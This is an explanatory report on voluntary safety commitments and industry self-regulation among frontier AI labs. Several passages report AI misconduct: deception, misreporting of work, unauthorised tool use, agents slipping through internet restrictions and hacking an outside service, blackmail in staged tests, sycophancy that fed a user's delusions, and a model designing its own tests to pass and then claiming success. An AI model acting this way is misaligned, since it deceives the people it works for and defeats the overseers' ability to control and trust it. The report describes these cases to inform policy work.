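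Public supervision didn't expose Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008. FINRA and the NASD had examined his brokerage for years without discovering the fraud, which he ran through an advisory business outside their jurisdiction. The SEC did have jurisdiction and had received detailed warnings, but it missed the fraud too. An AI standards body that examined only released models could have a similar blind spot, because a lab may use its most capable system internally for months.

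In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not constitutionally use that power without government supervision. An AI body that any lab could leave freely would avoid this problem, but only because it would have far less power.

The SEC also started a voluntary programme in 2004 that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged their exposure to the housing market. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling used this failure to argue that self-policing can supplement government regulation but can't replace it.

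### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for success?

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, co-author of the study of Responsible Care's early years, later said that effective programmes have outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Frontier AI already has forums, including the Frontier Model Forum and the regular meetings promised in the White House Accord. Outside pressure and impartial checks are much weaker, and so is the labs' financial stake in their rivals' safety, which mattered in nuclear power.

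Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a bad accident at one plant threatened every utility. The Price-Anderson Act reinforced that dependence by requiring all reactor operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this made the operators one another's insurers, and that they founded INPO when Three Mile Island made them realize it.

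**AI labs have no such pool.** If a model built by xAI caused a disaster, Anthropic would owe the victims nothing. The labs share a reputation, though, since a serious accident at one could bring strict laws for all of them. The chemical companies did too, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by working on public perception instead of fixing the underlying problem.

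Inspection of frontier labs is only partial. Anthropic has embedded evaluators, and signatories of the Accord have promised audits, but no one inspects every frontier lab against a common standard or tells the chief executives how their labs compare. Copying INPO's peer inspections would be difficult because an OpenAI researcher inspecting Google DeepMind could learn a great deal of commercial value. When INPO began, most utilities sold power in separate territories at regulated prices, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning much that was commercially useful.

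The available sanctions are light, and even the maximum penalty under California's disclosure law would be trivial for a frontier lab. INPO shows that a private body can do without the power to fine if someone else penalises the companies it judges poorly, as the nuclear insurer did. Insurers or large customers could do the same in AI by refusing to deal with a lab that failed an inspection. The reported plans for SAFA, the labs' proposed standards body, include nothing comparable.

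The US also has no agency like the NRC for AI. Rees described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because the utilities knew it could act if INPO's persuasion failed. No US agency licenses frontier models or has a standing power to halt one on safety grounds. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a general-purpose model, but only in the European market. A regulator with the power to intervene is the most important of the missing conditions, because the Peach Bottom case suggests that even expert inspectors with the industry's backing may need a regulator to act on their findings.

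### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Frontier AI has even fewer companies than nuclear power had, which should make it easier to reach an agreement and notice who breaks it, but makes the threat of expulsion less credible. FINRA can expel one of its thousands of firms without much effect on the market, whereas an AI body that expelled one of five or six leading labs could no longer monitor a large part of the industry. Labs also face much more competition than utilities did. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs in the 1980s lost money but usually kept its customers, while a lab that holds back a model may lose customers as well as money.

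AI also changes faster than nuclear power. INPO inspected a small number of known reactor designs at fixed sites. In the two years between its visits, a lab can train and replace several generations of models. The oil commission considered an equivalent of INPO for offshore drilling. ExxonMobil's chief executive suggested that INPO's approach might not fully fit an industry that kept moving to new places and technologies, and that objection applies even more strongly to AI.

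INPO and Responsible Care were both responses to disasters that their industries survived and learned from. The AI incidents of 2026 have been small by comparison. If labs wait for a disaster like Three Mile Island before they accept serious inspection, they are assuming that people can recover from the first major AI accident.

The hardest difference to overcome is the lack of an agreed measure of AI safety. Nuclear inspectors could count emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, but people can't yet agree even on whether the Claude break-ins were alignment failures. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because Congress had required chemical plants both inside and outside the programme to report their emissions in the same form. A law requiring every frontier lab to provide comparable test results and incident reports would let outsiders find out whether the labs' own rules work,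 while leaving those rules in place.

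## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

When AI companies made their first joint safety promises in 2023, no American law required them to report comparable results, so most of the evidence on whether they kept those promises is material they chose to publish. On that evidence, the leading labs have done much of what they promised on testing and reporting, but less on security. Their most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous, has weakened as competition has grown.

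### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study the risks to society, and support uses of AI such as detecting cancer early. They intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

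The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any available at the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company with weaker models could therefore sign without taking on any duties for its next model. The September version closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East went further than the White House commitments. Others have joined since, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Longterm Wiki's summary of the announcement says each signatory promised to publish a safety framework and define the point at which a model's risks would become "intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model beyond that point, which the White House commitments did not require.

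At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

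In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

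The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, about seven per company, so OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means little, though its 21-point lead over Apple is much harder to attribute to the scorers' judgement.

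Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none got full marks. Some of those zeros are unfair, because several signatories largely don't develop models and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. But for each of the three security questions, at least one company had published an answer, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

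Some of the high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them made no sound or image models and earned most of those points automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84%. All 16 had reported their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

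Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. For the rest, a zero could mean that a company had broken its promise or that it had kept it without saying so publicly. A company could also earn a point despite a poor record. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

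The scores also cannot show that signing changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, whereas the studies of Responsible Care had outsiders for comparison. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other signatories 41%, but the members include most of the leading developers, which had the most to report. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, within about six months of making a commitment, what they have done to meet it.

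### The Seoul promise and the AI Safety Index

Two of the original Seoul signatories, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), seem not to have met the basic requirement to publish a full framework. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risks, found that Z.ai had published no framework, and it told Mistral to publish a full one.

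Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks and updated them as American and European legal deadlines approached. The institute's reviewers found that these documents sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model. Without such a procedure, a company can publish a threshold, as it promised at Seoul, and still have no reliable way to stop when a model crosses it. At OpenAI, company leaders can override their internal safety advisory group.

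The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and survey answers from the companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. The table lists the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas. "Existential safety" concerns whether a company has a credible plan for keeping very advanced AI under control.

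| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | D- | F |

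The grades depend partly on how seriously the reviewers take existential risk. Leaving out existential risk would raise the simple average of Anthropic's grades from about 2.6 to 2.8 on the American four-point scale, enough for a B-. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions.

More seriously, the reviewers mostly saw what companies had disclosed. They could credit a lab for publishing a worrying test result, but if a lab published nothing, they couldn't tell whether its models were safer or it had never run the test. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. For example, OpenAI led the index in risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad set of tests, but hundreds of its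 agents hacked into Hugging Face that same summer.

A low grade for information sharing is still useful because it identifies a company whose promises outsiders can't check. A high grade is much weaker evidence that the company's models are safe. Both the index and the White House study are more useful for finding missing documents than for measuring how dangerous a company's models are.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

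In its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy required "ASL-3" safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction. These included strong protection against theft by criminals. If Anthropic had a model that needed this protection and was training another at least as capable, it wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". As a last resort, it would withdraw a released model or delete its weights.

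Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include maintaining its current protections against weapons misuse and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The industry recommendations include the stricter demand that a developer make a strong argument that its most capable models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations.

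An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make the strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to wait if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous.

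Uncertainty about competitors also makes delay less likely. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, all safe, and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. As in the repeated two-lab game, conditional promises work only if labs can see what their rivals are doing.

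Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they could help someone build a weapon, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory trial finished. The federal government had also done less about safety than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards that later models might need were more than any single company could put in place, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

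The difficulty of testing is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but it doesn't explain why a lab should keep developing a model when it can't tell whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic's argument for continuing is that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In Gan's model, even a lab that slows down alone does some good.

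Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on the terms of its old policy. The board could change them after consulting the company's outside trustees, and the company published the new version. In a footnote to the old policy, Anthropic also warned that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because it holds when pausing is hard, and Anthropic dropped this one before that situation arose. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to build models beyond an intolerable level of risk, which had no exception for competition.

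The rewrite strengthened the policy in other respects. Anthropic must now explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are taking the same risks anyway, its board and trustees must approve the report. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but competitors and the public can't rely on it to do so.

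### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

OpenAI had made its own safeguards conditional a year earlier. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, the company wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. OpenAI said it would make an adjustment only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, and kept its safeguards at "a level more protective".

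That last condition offers limited reassurance if it means only that OpenAI must remain more protective than the careless competitor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 90% of attempts to misuse a model and the competitor's block 20%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they blocked only 30% and still meet the condition. The least careful company would then strongly influence how careful the others had to be.

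OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes at the frontier. Anthropic argues for such clauses more fully in a footnote, saying that if another company has already created a serious danger, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This argument is most plausible for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second model with the same abilities.

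The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each misaligned model is a separate source of danger. Suppose four labs each build a model with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first lab creates a 10% risk, and the fourth adds about 7 percentage points. Each lab after the first can say it adds less risk than the one before, but the total still reaches 34%.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers described the pattern as a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the institute's index that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. Anthropic credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within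 months, in what it calls a race to the top. Conditional promises are now common among the same companies, so the pressure that spreads good practices has not been enough to protect the promise to pause, which is the most expensive to keep.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

Companies have also tightened their rules. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack by themselves.

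On 28 September OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to tell users accurately what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when this could be unsafe.

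OpenAI gave up a model that was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. It did so the day before its annual conference for software developers, a group it competes with Anthropic to win over. The Journal called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, in a report Mint reprinted as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persistent enough to be useful. GPT-6.1 Astra showed less of what OpenAI calls "laziness" but was worse at staying within its permissions.

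This is the best recent evidence that a lab's own tests can stop a product without a legal order. But the faults were bad for business too, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or uses services they haven't approved. Responsible Care similarly had better results on accidents than on pollution. A harder test would be a model that pleased its customers but endangered everyone else. OpenAI also acted about two weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown, when a careless release would have attracted more criticism than usual.

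Cancelling a release doesn't deal with the risks of using a model inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe in both settings but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*. Many of the security incidents known by then involved internal models that OpenAI had never planned to release, so even a strict release rule would not have prevented them. The week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it had paused training on its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

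## What safety work have rival labs done together?

In July 2023, AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to share information about risks. On 26 July, four of them announced a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, to help them do this. Rival labs have since exchanged security information through the Forum, tested each other's models once and written some research papers together. None of this work commits a lab to change or delay a product.

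### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum as an industry-funded non-profit. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and it still had six members two years later. To join, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety, and means to contribute. Requiring a track record on safety could keep out the companies whose mistakes the others have most reason to fear. xAI, which got an F in the latest AI Safety Index, is not a member.

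Each member has one seat on the board, and most of the directors listed in the annual report work in policy or public affairs. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Administration made up more than a third of its spending in both years.

The Frontier Model Forum works on biological risks, cyber risks, the labs' own security, and safety frameworks. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026. One brief, from March 2025, sorts biological safety test results into those a lab should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. Another, from May 2025, describes an emerging agreement among the companies on when a model's biological abilities call for more tests or stronger safeguards. Such guidance can spread good practice, but the annual report describes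 no procedure for checking whether members follow it.

Most of these publications deal with misuse. Only one of the 18 briefs has a title plainly about alignment. It covers monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million grant program for outside researchers. The four founding companies, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn paid into it. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until the institute began winding down in 2025. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11. The research group SecureBio used one of the grants to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, many with laboratory photographs, that measures how well a model can help someone fix problems in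 virus experiments. Labs, regulators and academics can all use the test.

This is useful work on a very small budget. American AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure. The whole fund equals about 1/8,000 of just $100 billion of that spending.

Critics doubted the Forum from the start. In 2023, ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals* quoted Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who saw "practically zero" chance that fierce competitors would find a common solution and get everyone to adopt it for both closed and open models. She was too pessimistic about finding common solutions, since the members have agreed on some guidance and paid for tests that others can use. She has been right so far about getting everyone to adopt them. Meta, which was absent at the launch and had released openly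 downloadable models, did join. But Mistral and the Chinese developers remain outside, and a safeguard that only six companies adopt doesn't protect anyone from other companies' models.

Kate Devlin of King's College London welcomed the Forum "in principle" but worried that it would focus on technical questions and neglect wider social ones. She also warned against conflicts of interest. The Forum has kept to technical risks, mainly weapons and hacking. The conflict of interest is clearest in the fund, where AI companies help pay for research into the dangers of their own products. The foundations' money reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

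### The information-sharing agreement of 2025

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and a report might name a suspected attacker or describe the method. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, hacking, or acting without human direction.

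If Google DeepMind discovers a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, it can share the jailbreak through the Forum's confidential channel, because the agreement covers vulnerabilities. The channel's rules protect trade secrets and are meant to keep the exchange within antitrust law. So far, only the other members can receive the information, and they may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, OpenAI could test its own models against the jailbreak or generate training data that teaches them to resist it, but it could not use the information just to make a better product.

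That last limit is hard to enforce because the same knowledge often serves both purposes. For example, a lab that learns how a rival measured a model's skill in virology also learns something about how to improve that skill.

Pooling can still help a lot if the same jailbreaks work on several companies' models. If each of the six members independently found 30% of these jailbreaks, together they would know about 88% of them, because the chance that all six miss a given one is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The real gain is probably smaller, since labs tend to look in the same places.

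Outsiders cannot tell how much the members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared. In February 2026 the Forum reported that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that this material helped the Forum write guidance and build test datasets for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, calls the first year's results promising and credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

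Neither document gives any figures or describes a specific fault that a member fixed, so readers cannot tell how many jailbreaks the members exchanged or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The Forum has good reason to keep the contents secret, since attackers could use a working jailbreak. But it could publish how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them and how many led to a fix, without helping anyone break into a model.

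The Forum also wants to keep this exchange separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority that something has gone wrong. It argues that companies would share less if doing so triggered a duty to report, and that near misses and other early warnings are better suited to a voluntary channel. The first point is plausible, but with a private channel a lab could warn its competitors about a dangerous fault without its customers or the government finding out. INPO's warnings to nuclear operators sometimes left the public uninformed in this way.

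The Forum plans to open the exchange to other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments. It has released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum will test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak a similar rating. If they do, members could agree more easily on which discoveries to share first.

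### Is sharing information about distillation safety work?

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to counter a commercial threat. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that they were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher" model, which is often much cheaper than building an equally capable model from scratch. Labs routinely distill their own models. Distillation is adversarial when an outsider does it against the terms of use, typically by sending a model huge numbers of questions and collecting the replies.

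The three companies hope to use the information they share to recognise such campaigns, identify who is behind them and cut them off. Cybersecurity companies have long shared information about attackers in a similar way. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. In February Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities this way. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress.

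On safety, the companies argue that a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Most Chinese labs also let anyone download their models, so nobody could recall a dangerous copy. If distillation gave such a model the ability to design pathogens a year before its developer could otherwise have achieved it, preventing the distillation would delay that danger by a year.

The commercial motive is at least as strong. American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the labs billions of dollars in profit each year, according to an unnamed person familiar with the findings. The labs would surely object even to a copy that kept every safeguard, because it would still undercut their prices. The three labs have not shown how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, so outsiders cannot estimate how much danger the exchange prevents.

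On this evidence, the exchange is mainly a way for the companies to protect their business, though it may also benefit safety. It is weak evidence of whether the labs would cooperate when safety costs them money. Even here, the three companies have held back because they are unsure what antitrust law allows them to tell each other about a shared competitor.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

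The most open cooperation between two rival labs came in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's models. Each published its results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. All six models were already available to the public, and each company accessed the other's through the ordinary developer interface.

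Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models that block dangerous requests or answers, because the filters would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models, not the finished products. For example, ChatGPT's filters might have stopped a request that GPT-4.1 complied with in a test.

Anthropic relied mainly on an AI auditor, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). A version of Claude Opus 4 played the part of users and invented unusual situations for the model under test. A second copy of Claude then scored the conversations, in nearly all cases without being told which model had taken part. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

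OpenAI (2025) instead used its existing tests to measure whether the Claude models followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, whether they resisted jailbreaks, how often they stated falsehoods, and whether they schemed. Scheming meant taking a forbidden action or lying about it afterwards. The table gives the main results from both companies.

| Behaviour | Tester | Main result |
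|---|---|---|
| Helping with serious misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help; o3 and Sonnet 4 were much more cautious |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) | Anthropic | A concern in every model except o3 |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
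| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused far less but gave more false answers |
| Scheming in 13 staged tasks | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall; almost no difference between the two companies |

The results on misuse were the most worrying. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users advice on buying nuclear materials, making bombs and attacking sports events. A direct request was usually enough, though sometimes the auditor had to try several times or give a flimsy excuse, such as research. Claude Opus 4 also complied with some of these kinds of requests, but it was more resistant and required more elaborate excuses.

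Sycophancy could also be dangerous. Some models first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, but began to encourage the delusions after a few more messages. This was especially common with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Even o3, which did best, once gave a simulated cancer patient detailed advice on gathering evidence that her oncologist was poisoning her, without ever questioning her story.

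The figures on false answers reflect a trade-off between answering wrongly and refusing too often. In one of OpenAI's two tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, but the Claude models attempted far fewer questions. If two models each get half their attempts right, one that attempts 30 questions out of 100 gives 15 false answers and 15 correct ones, while one that attempts 90 gives 45 of each. Which model is better depends on whether the user can check the answers. The Claude models' caution was also uneven. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music and still got only a quarter of those it answered right.

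**The tests were better at finding faults than at ranking models.** Both companies warned against precise comparisons. OpenAI's automatic grader marked some polite refusals by Claude as successful jailbreaks. After checking many cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that such errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on one jailbreak test. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had to alter the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so their blackmail rates can't be compared with other models'.

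There is some reason to trust the results, because each company published findings that favoured its competitor. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when they conflict with a user's. But each company chose which tests to run, and the two exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. That is a sensible way to catch errors, though it also let each company object to unwelcome findings, and outsiders can't see whether either did.

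### What the companies learned, and whether they did it again

OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests confirmed the strength of OpenAI's reasoning models and pointed to faults the company was already working on, including sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. It found some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios valuable, such as those about whistleblowing, because they covered situations that its own tests didn't. It also wanted more standardised testing software, and thought independent evaluators such as the British and American government institutes could help.

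Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models and ways to improve its tests. But Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises like this one to remain "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", because these take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would work better on a large scale, and Anthropic has released several of its own.

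Neither company appears to have published a second round since, although both called the first a pilot or an early step. No other pair of frontier labs seems to have publicly followed their example. Open test materials can partly make up for this, because any lab can run them on a rival's public model without asking. But published tests are easier to prepare for than a rival's private ones. A developer can train its models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score then means less.

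The exercise also left out the labs' newest internal models, which matter most for loss of control. All six models tested were already in public use, which reassured Anthropic that major surprises were unlikely. The newest internal models have no record of public use, and several of the incidents of 2026 involved such models. Few companies would give a competitor access to an unreleased model, since even a safety test could reveal how far ahead the company was. An independent evaluator is a safer choice, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has now agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had already done.

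### Joint research papers and warnings

Researchers at rival labs also write papers together. In 2025 a group that included OpenAI and Anthropic staff argued that reading a model's chain of thought is an effective but fragile way to notice scheming. OpenAI used this method in its half of the cross-evaluation. Given an impossible programming task, o3 wrote in its reasoning that the demand was unrealistic and that it could design its own tests to pass, then claimed to have finished. OpenAI found Opus 4's reasoning harder to interpret. A method that works well on one company's models may therefore work less well on another's, and researchers are more likely to discover this if they can compare models from several companies.

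A more recent example, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler, Braun and colleagues, 3 December 2026), is a mathematical study of why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. If a model exaggerates its results in one attempt out of ten, and those attempts tend to earn higher scores, training reinforces the exaggeration and it becomes more common, although nobody asked for it. The paper offers a way to measure such pressures, so that developers can find and change the parts of training that make a bad trait more common. This is alignment research in the strict sense, and any lab that uses reinforcement learning could apply it.

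Four of the seven authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research contributed one author each. According to a note on the paper, the research agenda is the Apollo authors' and doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the others or their employers. The paper is good evidence that scientists at competing labs can work together, particularly when an outside organisation leads, but much weaker evidence of cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic as companies, neither of which has promised to use the method.

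Companies have also cooperated on public warnings. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other technology companies joined the US government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers (post-quantum cryptography). Mowshowitz links the appeal to recent advances in breaking codes. Such a warning can do a lot of good if banks and governments act on it, but they have to do most of the work. Common standards for testing models would require more work from the labs. Three of the Forum's founders now want a separate body (SAFA) to write those standards.

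## What shared standards did the industry propose in 2026?

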